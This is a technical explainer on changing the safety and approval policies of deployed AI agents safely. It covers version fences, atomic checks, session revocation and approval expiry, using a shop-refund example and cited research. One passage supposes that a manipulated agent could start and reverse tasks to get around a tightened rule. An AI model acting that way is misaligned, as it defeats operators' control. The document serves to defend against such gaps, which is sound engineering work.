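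Two people can also edit the same policy at once. When incremental updates collide in OpenShell, its gateway fetches the latest revision, applies the second person's whole update to it, validates the result and tries again. This works because the update is a list of changes, such as "add this destination". A full replacement contains every rule, including those its author didn't mean to change, so a replacement based on version 41 could undo the changes made in version 42. A database can prevent this by requiring every write to include the version number it was based on and rejecting the write if a newer version exists.

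A component can delay new rules even when the main process is ready to load them. OpenClaw's plugins, for example, may have to finish their current work before they can reload. If a plugin takes too long, the main process keeps the previous working state and tries again when the plugin is free. All the pending changes then apply together. This avoids mixing old and new settings, but an unrelated plugin could apparently delay an urgent tightening of the rules. Restarting the main process applies the saved configuration in full. Operators can spot the delay because OpenClaw reports a hash, or digital fingerprint, of the applied configuration, which doesn't match the saved configuration's hash.

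If a background service fails to stop in time during a reload, OpenClaw marks it as degraded and lets the healthy services finish reloading. The system stays available, but its parts may be using different settings. For safety rules, it is better for every component to prepare the new version first and switch only when all are ready. The slowest component then determines how long the change takes, so designers should keep the number of components involved small.

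### Comparing a valid candidate with the active version

A new version can pass validation and still be a bad replacement for the old one. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Capability Evolution*, studied this problem with a simulated robot arm. They replaced the arm's skills, such as grasping and placing objects, but not its safety policy. Replacing the policy and keeping the skills raises the same question of whether a new part fits the rest of a running system.

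Their system compares each candidate with the active version in four ways. The interface check tests whether the rest of the software can still call the skill. The policy check tests whether the existing rules cover everything the new skill may do. The behaviour check compares records of both versions running, including their retries, rule violations and anomalies. The recovery check tests whether the system could still stop the skill safely or return to the old one. After registration and these checks, a candidate goes through a sandbox test and a shadow run, in which it receives the same inputs as the active version but controls nothing. The system then activates it, monitors it and can roll it back.

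The researchers tested 42 candidates, of which 18 were sound and 24 had planted faults. The initial checks blocked 18 of the faulty ones and none of the sound ones. The other six were close to the acceptance threshold, and the researchers report that later stages caught them. About 40% of the regressions were detected only in the shadow run.

In a longer test, the researchers ran six rounds of upgrades 15 times. When the system installed every candidate immediately, 60% of those activated in the final round led to unsafe behaviour, compared with none when it used the checks. Final task success was 72.9% without the checks, 67.4% with them and 65.5% with no upgrades at all. On these averages, the system with checks kept only 1.9 of the 7.4 percentage points gained by upgrading, although Qin and colleagues conclude that their method preserves most of the benefit. The difference between 72.9%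 and 67.4% wasn't statistically significant, but the researchers acknowledge they had too few runs to measure it reliably.

The zero in the safety result is also weaker evidence than it appears, because the researchers designed the faults to violate the same four kinds of compatibility that the system checks. They ran everything in simulation. In a further test with stricter and looser operating conditions, the system caught every faulty candidate but had a "false accept rate" of 54% to 64%. The rate rose as conditions became stricter, which the researchers attribute to the system rejecting more candidates, including good ones. The rate therefore probably reflects sound upgrades that the system rejected, and rejecting so many would be a serious drawback.

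A shadow run is much easier for a policy than for a robot. The shop can take yesterday's refund requests, evaluate each under versions 41 and 42, and list the decisions that differ. Refunds above $100 and up to $500 should change from automatic to needing approval. Any other difference means somebody made a mistake or forgot to describe part of the change. An equally simple interface check confirms that every approval rule refers to a tool that exists and that every tool has a rule.

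### Going back to earlier rules

Suppose version 42 loads correctly, but staff can't keep up with the approvals and want version 41 back. If they mark version 41 as current, the workers will ignore it because 41 is lower than 42. Removing that comparison would bring back the problem of delayed loads. Staff should instead copy the contents of version 41 into a new version 43, which the workers will load like any other. This also keeps the log clear, because a decision recorded under version 41 can only have come from a worker that hadn't yet loaded version 42.

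Version 43 needs validation even though its rules worked an hour earlier. Its approval rule refers to a tool called "refund", and if developers have since removed that tool from the payment software, the rule applies to nothing. It also needs review because it loosens the limit. Staff may prefer to restore the single refund tool and keep the lower limit until the fraud has stopped.

DefenseClaw has no policy history and no rollback command, so operators have to keep their own record of which version was active and when. Cisco advises them to keep their policy files in version control and reload corrected ones. OpenShell stores numbered revisions, and an operator can print an old one and use it to prepare a new policy.

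Rollback can fail too. When Qin and colleagues disturbed the robot's sensors, movements or surroundings after an upgrade, about 80% of rollbacks restored safe operation. Using earlier records rather than a new experiment, they estimated that this would fall to 58% if the system stopped checking before activation whether recovery was possible. Rolling back a policy doesn't require returning a robot arm to a safe position, but it can't recover refunds that a faulty version has already allowed.

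## When a rule changes between the check and the action

A worker can load each new policy version correctly and still pay a refund that the current policy forbids, as happens with the $300 refund in the earlier example.

| Time | Worker | Policy database | Payment service |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13:59:50 | Checks the refund under version 41 and allows it | Version 41, limit $500 | |
| 14:00:00 | | Version 42 arrives, limit $100 | |
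| 14:00:10 | | Version 42, limit $100 | Pays $300 |

The worker checks the refund against one complete version of the rules and gets the right answer, but that answer is out of date by the time the payment goes out, even though no component has failed. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use race, because the outcome depends on whether the rule change or the payment comes first.

The problem is older than AI agents. Ray (2004), in *Real-time update of access control policies*, describes an employee, John, who is allowed to run a long job that prints confidential financial records. While the job is running, the company suspects an insider and withdraws his permission. The system checked his rights only before the job began, so the printing continues.

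The risk grows with the length of the gap. At the earlier rate of three fraudulent $400 claims a minute, an average of one will be in the shop's 20-second gap when the limit falls. The shop can probably bear losing $400, but if the agent were deleting customers' records, even one deletion might do unacceptable harm.

### Two guarantees

Designers can aim for either of two guarantees, or both. The one-version guarantee is that every check of an action uses the same policy version. The current-version guarantee is that the version in force when the action takes effect permits it. Let A(v) be the set of actions that version v permits, and V(t) the version in force at time t. If the checks of an action a use versions v₁ to vₙ, and a takes effect at time t, the guarantees are:

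- one version: v₁ = v₂ = … = vₙ
- current version: a ∈ A(V(t))

The $300 refund meets the one-version guarantee because it was checked only once, under version 41. But V(14:00:10) is 42, and version 42 doesn't permit the refund without approval. Conversely, if one component checks an $80 refund under version 41 and another checks it under version 42, the current version permits the refund, but it fails the guarantee because its approval can't be logged under a single version.

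For a routine change to the refund limit, the one-version guarantee may be enough, because a few refunds at the old limit in the first 20 seconds won't matter. But if staff are lowering the limit to stop a fraud, they need the current-version guarantee.

*Enforcing Policy and Data Consistency of Cloud Transactions* (Iskander, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2011) draws a similar distinction for databases spread over several servers, each with its own copy of the policy. A transaction is a group of operations that succeed or fail together. Under "view consistency", all the servers in a transaction use the same policy version, which may be an old one. Under "global consistency", they all use the latest. In the paper's example, a salesman named Bob reads a customer database and receives a credential recording that he may do so. His company then moves him to another region and changes the policy, but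 the change hasn't reached the inventory database, which accepts the credential and lets him in. Both databases applied the same old version, so the transaction met view consistency even though, by the end, Bob should no longer have had access to either database.

Research on computer networks shows why the one-version guarantee matters. In *Abstractions for Network Update*, Reitblatt, Foster and colleagues (2012) studied how to change the rules in a network's switches while data packets are passing through. In their example, an entry switch sends guests' traffic to a filter that blocks remote logins, and the operator wants to move guests to a different filter. If the entry switch changes before the new filter is ready, guests' remote logins get through, although neither the old configuration nor the new one permits them. Changing every switch at once wouldn't solve the problem, because a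 packet halfway across the network would be handled under the old rules at some switches and the new rules at others.

Reitblatt and colleagues' solution is per-packet consistency, which means that each packet follows either the old configuration or the new one throughout. The operator first installs the new rules on the inner switches, where they apply only to packets stamped with the new version number. The entry switches then start stamping packets with that number. Reitblatt and colleagues proved that such an update preserves every property of individual packets' paths that holds in both configurations. They also proved that any update preserving all such properties must be per-packet consistent.

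In the shop example, the theorem covers the rule "no refund above $500 without approval", which is true of both versions 41 and 42 and so holds throughout the change. It doesn't cover "no refund above $100 without approval", because that is true only of version 42. The theorem also doesn't cover timing. A packet with the old stamp may follow the old rules long after the new ones arrive, as the $300 refund does.

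### Letting old work finish

One way to avoid the race is to change the rules only when no transaction is in progress. Kramer and Magee (1990), in *The evolving philosophers problem*, developed a general method for altering a distributed system while it runs. Before replacing a component, the system brings it to a state called quiescence. A quiescent component is not taking part in any transaction and will not start one, and no other component has started or will start a transaction that needs it. A change made in that state leaves the system consistent and barely disturbs the rest of it. The people who write the rules for such changes don't need to know what the application is doing internally.

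To reach quiescence, the shop would stop checking new refunds at 14:00:00, wait 20 seconds for the payment service to pay those already checked, switch to version 42 and resume checking. Both guarantees would hold, but the $300 refund would still go through at 14:00:10 because version 42 would not take effect until 14:00:20. Quiescence meets the current-version guarantee by postponing the new rule, so it suits planned maintenance better than responding to fraud.

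It also requires knowing when the last piece of old work has ended. Sukapuram and Barua (2023), in *Enhanced Algorithms for Consistent Network Updates*, point out that the two-phase network update doesn't specify how to detect that the last packet under the old rules has left and those rules can be deleted. The shop could count unfinished refunds by version and wait for version 41's count to reach zero. Waiting a fixed 20 seconds works only if no payment ever takes longer.

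### A second check just before the effect

The simplest way to apply the new limit to work already in progress is to check again immediately before paying. Just before 14:00:10, the worker reads the version number in the database, finds 42, loads that version and checks the refund again. The refund now needs approval, so the worker sends it to staff. The worker must read the version number from the database rather than rely on its own snapshot, because it polls only every 30 seconds and may not have loaded version 42 yet, in which case it could repeat the outdated check.

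A second check shortens the gap but doesn't close it. If 50 milliseconds pass between the second check and the payment, then at three fraudulent claims a minute, a claim will fall into that gap in about one in 400 rule changes.

*HALO* (Park, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) tested a late check of this kind. HALO is a protocol for agents whose replies contain several parts, such as a notice, a sensor report and a command to a drone. It checks each part when the reply arrives and checks each command again just before sending it. It does the last check and sends the command within a critical section, a stretch of code that other tasks can't interrupt with a conflicting step.

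The researchers replayed recorded replies and changed the conditions after the first check. In 72 cases, newer data had replaced the data that part of a reply depended on. The system let all 72 outdated parts through without the late check and none with it. In simulated flights, all 50 outdated commands reached the flight controller without the late check, and none did with it. HALO also withheld the outdated command in all ten runs with a small physical drone.

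The researchers placed the changes in the interval that only the late check covers, so these results show that an early check can't catch a late change, but they don't measure how often late changes happen. The paper is a preprint and had not been peer-reviewed. It studies changes in sensor readings, traffic and authorizations while the catalog of rules stays fixed. HALO records the catalog's version with each approval, so a similar check could probably detect a new rule, but its proofs assume that the catalog doesn't change.

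The late check itself was fast, with a highest median time of 0.035 milliseconds for up to 16 dependencies and 32 items of data. That excludes the time to evaluate the domain's own rules and carry out the action. For the shop, the extra database read would probably take far longer than the comparison.

Blocking a refund late can also leave a reply wrong, because the agent may already have written "your refund has gone through". HALO handles this by recording which parts of a reply depend on others. In the replay, it kept all 248 parts that were still valid, whereas rejecting whole replies kept none. A filter that judged each part separately also kept all 248, but in all 70 cases it let through a part whose prerequisite it had blocked. The shop should likewise hold the message to the customer until the payment service confirms the refund.

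An agent can also create a race by itself when it reads something with one tool and acts on it with another. In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) took 66 banking, travel, messaging and office tasks from AgentDojo, a test suite for agents, and judged by hand that 56 could go wrong if somebody changed the data between two calls. They then tried three defences with GPT-4o as the main model.

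An automatic monitor for risky pairs of tool calls caught 25% of the vulnerable sequences in the suite's reference solutions but only 14% in the agent's own plans, where it separated vulnerable from safe sequences little better than guessing. Rewriting the user's request to discourage risky plans reduced the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53. Combining two calls into one tool shortened the gap from an average of 1.70 seconds to 0.07 in the messaging tasks. With all three defences, the share of executed runs containing a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%, a difference of two or three tasks out of 66.

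The combined tool shortened the gap because the model no longer had to process the first result and choose the next step. Lilienthal and Hong describe these tools as atomic, but another program could still change the data in the remaining 0.07 seconds. This result gives the shop a reason to put the second check in the payment code rather than in the system prompt, where the check would depend on the model following the instruction and would take it extra time.

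This study also covers changes in the agent's environment rather than in the rules. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, lists only two papers on the race between check and action: *Mind the Gap* and a study of ten browser agents, in which a web page can change between the agent's plan and its action. Older work on databases is a better guide to what should happen when the policy changes.

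### Checking and paying in one transaction

If the policy and the payments are in the same database, a transaction can close the gap completely:

```
begin transaction
    read the limit and lock its row against changes
    if amount > limit: roll back and send to staff
    record the payment
commit
```

If the refund gets the lock first, version 42 waits until the payment is complete. If version 42 gets it first, the refund waits and then reads the new limit. In both cases, the refund is paid only if the version in force at that moment permits it.

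The lock is essential because in many databases an ordinary read doesn't stop anyone else from changing the row. Without the lock, a transaction could read $500 and then commit the payment after version 42 had arrived. The transaction should also be short, because if it held the lock for the full 20 seconds, an urgent change would have to wait behind refunds it was supposed to stop.

Ray avoids that wait by giving policy changes priority. A transaction must take a "deploy lock" on the policy that authorizes it before it reads or writes anything. To change the policy, the system first aborts every transaction holding a deploy lock on it. Ray calls a transaction "policy-secure" if some policy authorizes each of its reads and writes throughout the operation. She proved that if all transactions follow the locking rules and release no lock until they have acquired all they need, every completed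 transaction is policy-secure. The outcome is also the same as if the transactions had run one at a time in some order. Ray and Xin (2003) had proposed two algorithms with these aims, which differ in how much work can go on at once. Ray and Xin's *Implementing Real-Time Update of Access Control Policies* extended the approach to adding and deleting whole policies.

The basic scheme aborts some transactions unnecessarily. When the shop lowers its limit to $100, the scheme would abort an $80 refund that both versions of the rule permit. Ray's finer test is whether the transaction and the policy change would produce the same result in either order. In her example of a hotel database, a supervisor's room reservation can continue while a manager removes the clerks' rights, because the order doesn't affect the result. The shop can use a simpler version by checking each unfinished refund under version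 42 and stopping only those that fail.

When a transaction involves several databases, no single lock covers it. Iskander and colleagues adapted two-phase commit, a standard protocol in which a coordinator first checks whether every server can complete the transaction, then has them all complete or cancel it. In their version, each server also reports whether its policy permits the transaction and which policy version it used. If the versions differ, the coordinator has the outdated servers update and report again. It commits the transaction only when every server uses the newest version and permits the transaction.

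Under view consistency, "newest" means the highest version among the replies, so three servers that all have version 41 can still commit the $300 refund. Global consistency requires the coordinator to ask a master server for the latest version number. With three servers, ordinary two-phase commit takes 12 messages. By the researchers' formulas, view consistency takes at most 18, and global consistency takes 20 if the servers have to answer twice. If the coordinator asks the master again each round, the number of messages for global consistency has no upper limit, since the policy could keep changing.

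Designers must also decide how often to check during a transaction. For ten operations under view consistency, checking only at the end takes at most 19 policy evaluations, while rechecking all the earlier operations before each new one takes 55. Iskander and colleagues recommend leaving the decisive check until the end when transactions are usually shorter than the interval between policy changes. A 20-second refund is well within that interval.

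Even global consistency leaves a small gap, because version 43 can arrive after the coordinator reads the latest version number but before the servers commit. Locking the master policy would close the gap, but every policy change would then have to wait for transactions in progress.

### A minimum version at the payment service

The shop's payment service is separate from the policy database and can't share its locks, but it can enforce a fence. The service stores the lowest policy version it accepts, and each payment request carries the number of the version under which a worker approved it. The service rejects any request with a lower number, and it can do this without any information about refund limits.

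The service has to compare the numbers and record the payment in a single transaction, or the same race will occur there. It must also keep the minimum on disk and never lower it, so that it doesn't accept old approvals again after a restart.

A worker can defeat the fence by looking up the active policy version twice, a mistake that is easy to miss. In the pseudocode for making a decision, the worker reads its active policy once, as p, and the request must carry p's version number. If the worker looks up the active version again when it sends the request, a refund that it checked under version 41 may go out with the number 42, and the service will pay it.

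For an urgent tightening change, the order of operations is:

1. Staff validate version 42 and store it where the workers can load it.
2. They raise the payment service's minimum from 41 to 42. A payment that the service has already started to record finishes first, and the service refuses every later request numbered 41.
3. The service confirms the new minimum. Only now can staff say that no more refunds will go through under the old limit.
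4. A worker whose request fails loads version 42 and checks the refund again, instead of dropping it.
5. Once all forty workers report version 42 and no refunds approved under version 41 remain, staff can retire version 41.

Staff must not skip the validation. If no worker could load version 42, the fence would stop every refund until staff published a corrected version 43.

A fence reduces availability somewhat even when everything works. Staff can limit this loss by waiting for the workers to load version 42 before raising the minimum, but the old limit then lasts longer. The table assumes that the change starts at 14:00:00, a worker can take 32 seconds to load the new version, and no worker reuses a cached decision.

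| Method | Latest payment under the old limit | Effect on refunds that both versions permit |
|---|---|---|
| No fence or second check | 14:00:52 | None |
| Load version 42 everywhere, then raise the minimum | 14:00:32 | Workers must recheck those still awaiting payment under version 41 |
| Raise the minimum, then let workers load version 42 | 14:00:00 | Workers can't get any paid until they load version 42, up to 32 seconds later |

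The 52 seconds in the top row consist of 32 seconds for the slowest worker to load the new version and 20 seconds for a refund it approved just before loading it. In the bottom row, most of the delay comes from polling. If a refused request makes a worker load the new version immediately, as in step 4, the delay for that worker falls to about two seconds plus the time needed to recheck and resubmit the refund. That short delay is acceptable during a fraud. For a routine change, staff can use the order in the middle row and avoid most of the interruption.

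### Tightening, loosening and doing both

The race can break the current-version guarantee only when a change removes permissions. If version 43 loosens version 42, then A(42) ⊆ A(43), and everything the workers approved under version 42 remains permitted. The only outdated answers are refusals. For example, a worker may send a $300 refund to staff just before the limit goes back up, and staff can then approve it.

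The payment service's minimum should therefore stay at 42 when version 43 loosens the rules. Raising it would reject valid approvals and make workers repeat checks without improving safety. Ray's locking rules also distinguish loosening from tightening. A "relaxation", which reduces nobody's rights, lets running transactions continue, while a "restriction" aborts those that depend on the policy.

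The order in which components change also differs. When an update only adds new paths to a network, Reitblatt and colleagues install the inner rules before opening the entrance. When it only removes paths, they close the entrance, wait for packets in flight to leave, and then remove the inner rules. If the shop's payment service has its own cap, staff should likewise raise that cap before the workers start approving larger refunds. When staff need to tighten a rule urgently, they shouldn't wait for old work to finish, because that work includes the refunds they want to stop.

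Some changes tighten one rule and loosen another. Suppose version 44 lowers the refund limit and also lets the agent issue store credit without approval. Ray classifies any such change as a restriction. This is the safe choice, and the shop can follow it by raising the minimum version to 44. Workers then have to recheck everything in flight, and the store credit change has to wait for the same release as the urgent refund limit.

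Alternatively, staff can split the change in two, as in the earlier network allowlist example. Version 44 contains only the lower limit, and staff raise the minimum to 44. Version 45 adds the store credit when it is ready, and the minimum stays at 44.

Adding something to a policy can relax it or tighten it, which makes changes harder to classify. In Ray's model, rules only grant rights, so adding a user, an object or a right always relaxes the policy. A language such as Cedar also has rules that forbid, and adding a forbid rule tightens the policy. If staff can't tell what a change does, they should treat it as a tightening, because the worst result if they're wrong is some unnecessary checking.

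### Effects in systems that nobody can fence

A bank's transfer system or a customer's inbox will not check policy versions. Once the shop has sent the bank an instruction to pay $300, raising a minimum in the shop's own software won't stop the payment. Transactions don't help either. Iskander and colleagues assume that a transaction releases no data to users until it commits, so the system can undo an unfinished one before anyone sees it. An agent that sends an email halfway through a task breaks this assumption. Similarly, Ray's method would stop John's print job but couldn't take back the pages he had already collected.

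The shop can still put the fence in its own gateway in front of the bank. The current-version guarantee then applies to the handover. No instruction leaves the shop under an outdated policy, but one that has already left may take effect after the change. HALO's guarantee has a similar limit, since it covers the call to the drone's control interface and not the drone's movements. If the bank takes ten seconds to act and the rate of fraud is the same, instructions already sent will cost the shop an average of $200 each time it tightens the limit.

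A business can reduce the loss by allowing more time to cancel actions. If the gateway holds outgoing refunds for five minutes, staff can cancel the ones that version 42 forbids. Customers will wait longer and more refunds will be pending at any moment, but fewer will be too late to cancel when the rules change. Some payment systems also let a business reserve money first and transfer it later, which gives the gateway another chance to check. For refunds already sent, the log should record the policy version, the time of sending and the bank's confirmation, so staff can list those that took effect after the change and try to recover them.

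If the connection breaks just after the gateway sends an instruction, the worker can't tell whether the bank has paid the refund. Sending the instruction again might pay the customer twice. Checking it again under version 42 would block it, and the log might then show a refusal for a refund the customer has already received. The worker should ask the bank what happened to the original instruction before applying either version of the rules.

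## Sessions, approvals and connections that began under the old rules

The shop pays a refund within 20 seconds of checking it, but a customer's session can last two hours, and a request for approval may wait all weekend. When version 42 arrives, operators have to decide how far the new limit applies to work that began under version 41.

Access control has traditionally left this question open. As Park and Sandhu (2004) observed in *The UCONABC Usage Control Model*, the usual system checks a request before granting access and then lets the access continue without further checks. Their model adds ongoing authorization, in which the system keeps checking while the access lasts:

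stopped(s, o, r) ⇐ ¬onA(ATT(s), ATT(o), r)

Here, s is a user, o is the object being used, and r is the right the user is exercising. ATT stands for their attributes, such as the user's role. onA is a condition that must stay true, and if it becomes false, the system revokes the right and stops the use. In one of Park and Sandhu's examples, ten people may use an object at once. When an eleventh arrives, the system admits that person and cuts off whoever started first.

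The model leaves designers to decide how often to test the condition. *A general obligation model and continuity* (2008) criticized the model for oversimplifying the idea of a usage session and lacking a comprehensive way to enforce rules during one.

### Five ways to treat open sessions

Suppose 600 sessions are open at 14:00:00 and their remaining time is spread evenly over two hours. If each keeps the snapshot it started with, the number still following the $500 limit after t minutes is:

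N(t) = 600 × (1 − t/120)

After 30 minutes, 450 sessions still have the old limit. If all the fraudulent claims come from these sessions, starting at three a minute and falling as sessions end, the shop will pay 180 of them, or $72,000. The loss could be larger, because a fraudster who notices that an old session still works will keep it open.

The table compares this choice with four others, assuming that every worker has loaded version 42 by 14:30.

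| Choice | Open sessions with the $500 limit at 14:30 | Changes it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Let the session finish under the old rules | 450 | Loosening changes, and new tools or data formats that would confuse a half-done task |
| Switch at the next turn | Only those still busy with a turn that began before the change | Routine tightening |
| Switch at the next tool call | None | Urgent tightening |
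| Stop new sessions and let old ones drain | 450, while new customers wait | Changes where the old and new versions can't run side by side |
| Cancel open sessions | None | Withdrawn permissions and suspected attacks |

**Finishing under the old rules.** Temporal is a platform for running long multi-step programs called workflows. Developers can "pin" a workflow so that it runs to completion on the version of the code it started with, or set it to "auto-upgrade" so that it moves to each new version as they release it, according to Temporal's *Worker Versioning*. Policy changes involve the same trade-off as these code changes. A pinned workflow never has to handle a change that is incompatible with its earlier steps, but developers have to write patches for an auto-upgrade workflow so that work begun on the old version can continue on the new one.

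Pinning works badly for very long tasks. Temporal's *Roll out and pin Workflows* warns that such tasks can keep an old version from draining, and that moving them to a newer build only gives that build the same problem. Operators can use a single command to move every workflow from a faulty version to a corrected one, and the shop would need something similar for sessions pinned to version 41. A fence also blocks pinned sessions. Once the payment service refuses requests numbered below 42, a session pinned to version 41 can't pay even a $10 refund.

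**Switching at the next turn.** A turn is a customer's message and everything the agent does before it replies. For some settings that govern chat messages, OpenClaw applies a new policy from the next turn, and any turn it has already admitted finishes under the old one. In the shop, a turn takes seconds, so the delay can do little harm. But a programming agent may work for an hour on one message and make hundreds of tool calls, all under the old rules.

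For AI agents and chatbots that run for weeks, Temporal recommends a similar arrangement. The workflow stays pinned to one version during each run and moves to the new version when it starts the next. Temporal's *Upgrade on Continue-as-New*, which describes this feature as a public preview, warns that a sleeping workflow doesn't detect a new version until it executes a step. Operators can wake it with a signal. A sleeping session can't break a new safety rule, but when it wakes, it has to check for one before doing anything else. The new run may also fail if it can't read the data the old one passed on.

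**Switching at the next tool call** also covers long turns, but a task may then have some steps under the old version and some under the new. Ma, Baresi and colleagues (2011) proposed a criterion for switching safely in *Version-consistent dynamic reconfiguration of component-based distributed systems*. Largely the same researchers, Baresi, Ghezzi and colleagues, developed it in *Efficient Dynamic Updates of Distributed Components Through Version Consistency*. In their example, a web portal gets a security token from a login component and passes it to a processing component, which asks the login component to verify it. If engineers replace the login component between those two calls, and the new version encrypts tokens differently, it can't verify the token that the old version issued. This happens even though the component was idle and seemed safe to replace.

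A task is version-consistent if every part of it, including work it hands to other components, uses the same version of each component. Engineers can therefore replace the login component before the task first uses it or after its last use. To find such a moment, the system records which components each task has used and may still use. It can replace an idle component unless some task has already used it and might use it again. The researchers proved that no algorithm can decide, for every possible update, whether switching at a given idle moment would give correct results. Their criterion is stricter than necessary, but a program can check it.

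In the shop, an agent may plan to call "refund" and then find, after the change, that only "small refund" and "large refund" exist. A capable model can usually read the error and try again. Version consistency would prevent the error, so it is a good test for changes to tools and data formats. But like the one-version guarantee, it can't enforce an urgent limit.

**Draining.** If two versions can't run side by side, Baresi and colleagues hold back new tasks that would use the component until the old tasks have finished with it, because a busy system may never have a quiet moment otherwise. But holding tasks back can cause a deadlock if an old task needs something that a held-back task has locked.

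Draining by session would close the shop to new customers for up to two hours, while draining by turn would take seconds. OpenClaw drains requests this way when it replaces a plugin. New requests pause and then continue with the replacement, so users don't have to resend them. If the old work is unfinished after the chat connections stop, OpenClaw keeps trying for up to 60 seconds and then restores the previous plugin. Restoring the old version is reasonable for a plugin, but staff lowering a limit to stop fraud should cancel whatever work remains at the deadline.

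**Cancelling.** A check on new connections does not affect those already open, and some stay open for hours. According to NVIDIA, when a reload changes OpenShell's rules, the supervisor closes connections tied to the previous policy version. These include web connections that a client keeps open for reuse, WebSockets (which carry messages in both directions) and long response streams. If OpenShell has been inspecting a WebSocket's messages, it closes the connection with code 1012, which the client's developers can use to tell a policy change from a network fault. Most clients reconnect automatically, and OpenShell then applies the current policy.

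NVIDIA doesn't limit these closures to connections that the new rules forbid, so adding a harmless destination to the rules could apparently cut off a stream to a different one. An interrupted client may also repeat a request that had already succeeded.

### Revocation in OpenClaw

OpenClaw is more selective about which work it stops when an operator narrows a user's role. It rechecks each connection and each run (a task it has accepted) against the permissions granted to that connection or run. Removing a permission that another one already includes, such as an administrator's separate right to read, interrupts nobody.

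If the operator later restores the role, the stopped work stays stopped. For example, a run might start waiting for a slow tool at 13:59. Staff withdraw its permission at 14:00 because they suspect an attack, restore it for everyone at 14:20, and the tool answers at 14:21. If the system compared the run's permissions only at the start and the end, it would find no difference and let the run continue. The system therefore has to record the withdrawal when it happens. It could keep a counter for each permission, increase it at every withdrawal, and refuse to continue any run that started when the count was lower.

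If operators change how clients must connect, clients may need to reconnect, but OpenClaw generally lets accepted work continue if its owner's permissions haven't changed. Changing the shared password, however, also revokes work that began under the old one, which is a sensible precaution because someone who stole the password could have started that work.

OpenClaw applies some changes only to new work. If an operator selects a different command shell, open terminals keep the old one. But if the operator disables terminals, OpenClaw closes the open ones, and enabling terminals again doesn't bring them back.

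### How long a human approval counts

A $700 refund needs a person's approval under both version 41 and version 42. Suppose a staff member approves one at 13:58, and the agent is ready to pay it at 14:05, after the customer has confirmed some details. The approval should still count because it meets version 42's requirement. But a $300 refund that a worker let through without approval at 13:58 needs a person's approval before the agent pays it at 14:05.

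The $700 approval wouldn't be enough if version 42 required two people to approve refunds above $500, or banned refunds on that product. The worker therefore has to compare the approval with the current rule. Each approval should record who gave it, the exact action and arguments, the policy version in force at the time, and when the approval expires.

```
before running action a with approval p:
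    v = current policy version
    if v forbids a: refuse
    if v needs no approval for a: run it
    if p covers a different action or arguments: ask again
    if p has expired or staff have cancelled it: ask again
    if p meets v's requirement for a: run it
    otherwise: ask for whatever is missing
```

The check doesn't use the recorded policy version, but staff can. If they learn that the fraudsters fooled approvers with forged photographs, they can cancel at once every approval given under version 41.

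According to OpenClaw's *Exec approvals*, approval to run a command on a connected machine covers the exact arguments and working folder and, where relevant, the environment settings and the program's location. If the command runs a script, OpenClaw also tries to tie the approval to that file and refuses to run the script if it has changed since approval. OpenClaw describes this protection as best-effort because it can't account for everything a program might load.

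Approvals can be much broader in OpenAI's toolkit for building agents. OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop* explains that a run pauses when a tool call needs approval, and a person can then approve that call or approve the tool for the rest of the run. In the shop, someone who approved the refund tool for the rest of the run after seeing a $150 refund would also be approving a later $5,000 refund. A change that tightens the rules should cancel such approvals, because nobody has looked at the later actions they cover.

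Approval requests can also become outdated before anyone answers them. Cloudflare's *Human in the loop* describes an approval step that can wait for months without keeping the agent running. By then, the reviewer may be judging the request by rules that are several versions old. The application should recheck the request against the current rules before displaying it and again before acting on the answer.

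Expiry times limit the damage from old approvals, but shortening them may not affect approvals already given. OpenClaw applies a new expiry time only to new approvals. If an operator cut the time from a day to ten minutes, an approval issued a minute earlier would remain valid for almost a day. By contrast, OpenClaw rechecks the current policy before it automatically admits a new device.

### Queued jobs, scheduled tasks and subagents

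A worker should check a queued job when it takes the job from the queue, even if another worker checked the job when it entered the queue. OpenClaw handles its own software updates this way. When the countdown to an automatic update ends, it rechecks whether automatic updates are enabled and which release channel to use. If it has already begun installing an update, it continues with that update.

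Suppose the agent queues thirty $300 refunds at 13:50 for payment at 02:00. Under version 42 they all need approval, and nobody is at work at 02:00 to give it. When staff store a change that tightens the rules, they should immediately check the queue against it, so that they learn about the refunds in the afternoon.

By the time a scheduled task runs, the person who created it may have changed jobs. Each time the task starts, the system should check the current policy and that person's current permissions, rather than rely on a copy of the permissions saved when the task was created.

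A subagent is an agent that another agent starts to do part of its work. At every time t, it should be able to do only what the main agent can do:

A_sub(t) ⊆ A_main(t)

If a subagent copies the main agent's permissions when it starts, its permissions are correct only until the main agent's change. When a task's owner loses the permissions the task depends on, OpenClaw also revokes any work the task has delegated. Otherwise, a subagent could keep paying refunds for a session that has been cancelled.

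The system has to follow the whole chain of delegation. Baresi and colleagues criticize an earlier method, tranquillity, that tracks only a task's direct subtasks. In the portal example, the processing component makes the second call to the login component, so tranquillity would miss the connection and permit the unsafe switch. Their method labels all the work with the original task's identifier. If the shop did the same, staff could find and cancel a session's subagents and queued jobs by searching for one identifier.

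Each job also needs its own policy version number. According to Temporal, an auto-upgrade workflow can move to a new version while one of its steps is still waiting in a queue. If the shop's sessions worked this way, you couldn't tell from a session's current version which version its outstanding jobs came from.

Approvals for subagents need similar care. In OpenAI's toolkit, starting a subagent can require approval, and so can using one of its tools. Approval requests from subagents appear in the outer run, so the application can show them all to a person together.

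### Tasks caught halfway

Suppose the agent handling a returned camera has to cancel the order, refund $300 and email a confirmation. If version 42 arrives just after the cancellation and the worker blocks the refund, the customer has neither the camera nor the money. The remedy is simple in this case because version 42 still allows the refund with approval, and staff can review such cases first.

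Stopping a task partway can do more damage in technical work. An agent that is changing a database password may have updated the database but not the programs that connect to it. If an operator cancels the task then, those programs lose access. It is better to let the agent finish unless the new rule is meant to prevent that change. OpenClaw similarly never discards unfinished writes to force a plugin replacement through.

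If the task can't be allowed to finish, the system can run compensating steps, which are new actions that reverse the effects of earlier ones. If version 42 banned camera refunds, the agent could reinstate the cancelled order. This is weaker than rolling back a database transaction, because other people may already have acted on the change, such as by buying the camera. The software should record how to reverse each step before taking it, so that if the task stops, it can work backwards through those records. Each reversal has to be safe to repeat in case the process crashes partway through.

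A stricter policy may block the compensating steps too. If version 42 also stops the agent from editing orders, the agent can't reinstate the one it cancelled. Designers can allow an exception, but they should restrict it to the order number and amount in the task's log. A manipulated agent with general permission to undo actions could get around the new rule by starting tasks just to reverse them.

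Some steps, such as sending a confirmation email, can't be undone. These should come as late in the task as possible, with another policy check just before the first of them. If the rules change before then, the software can still undo the task, but afterwards it usually has to finish the task or hand it to a person.

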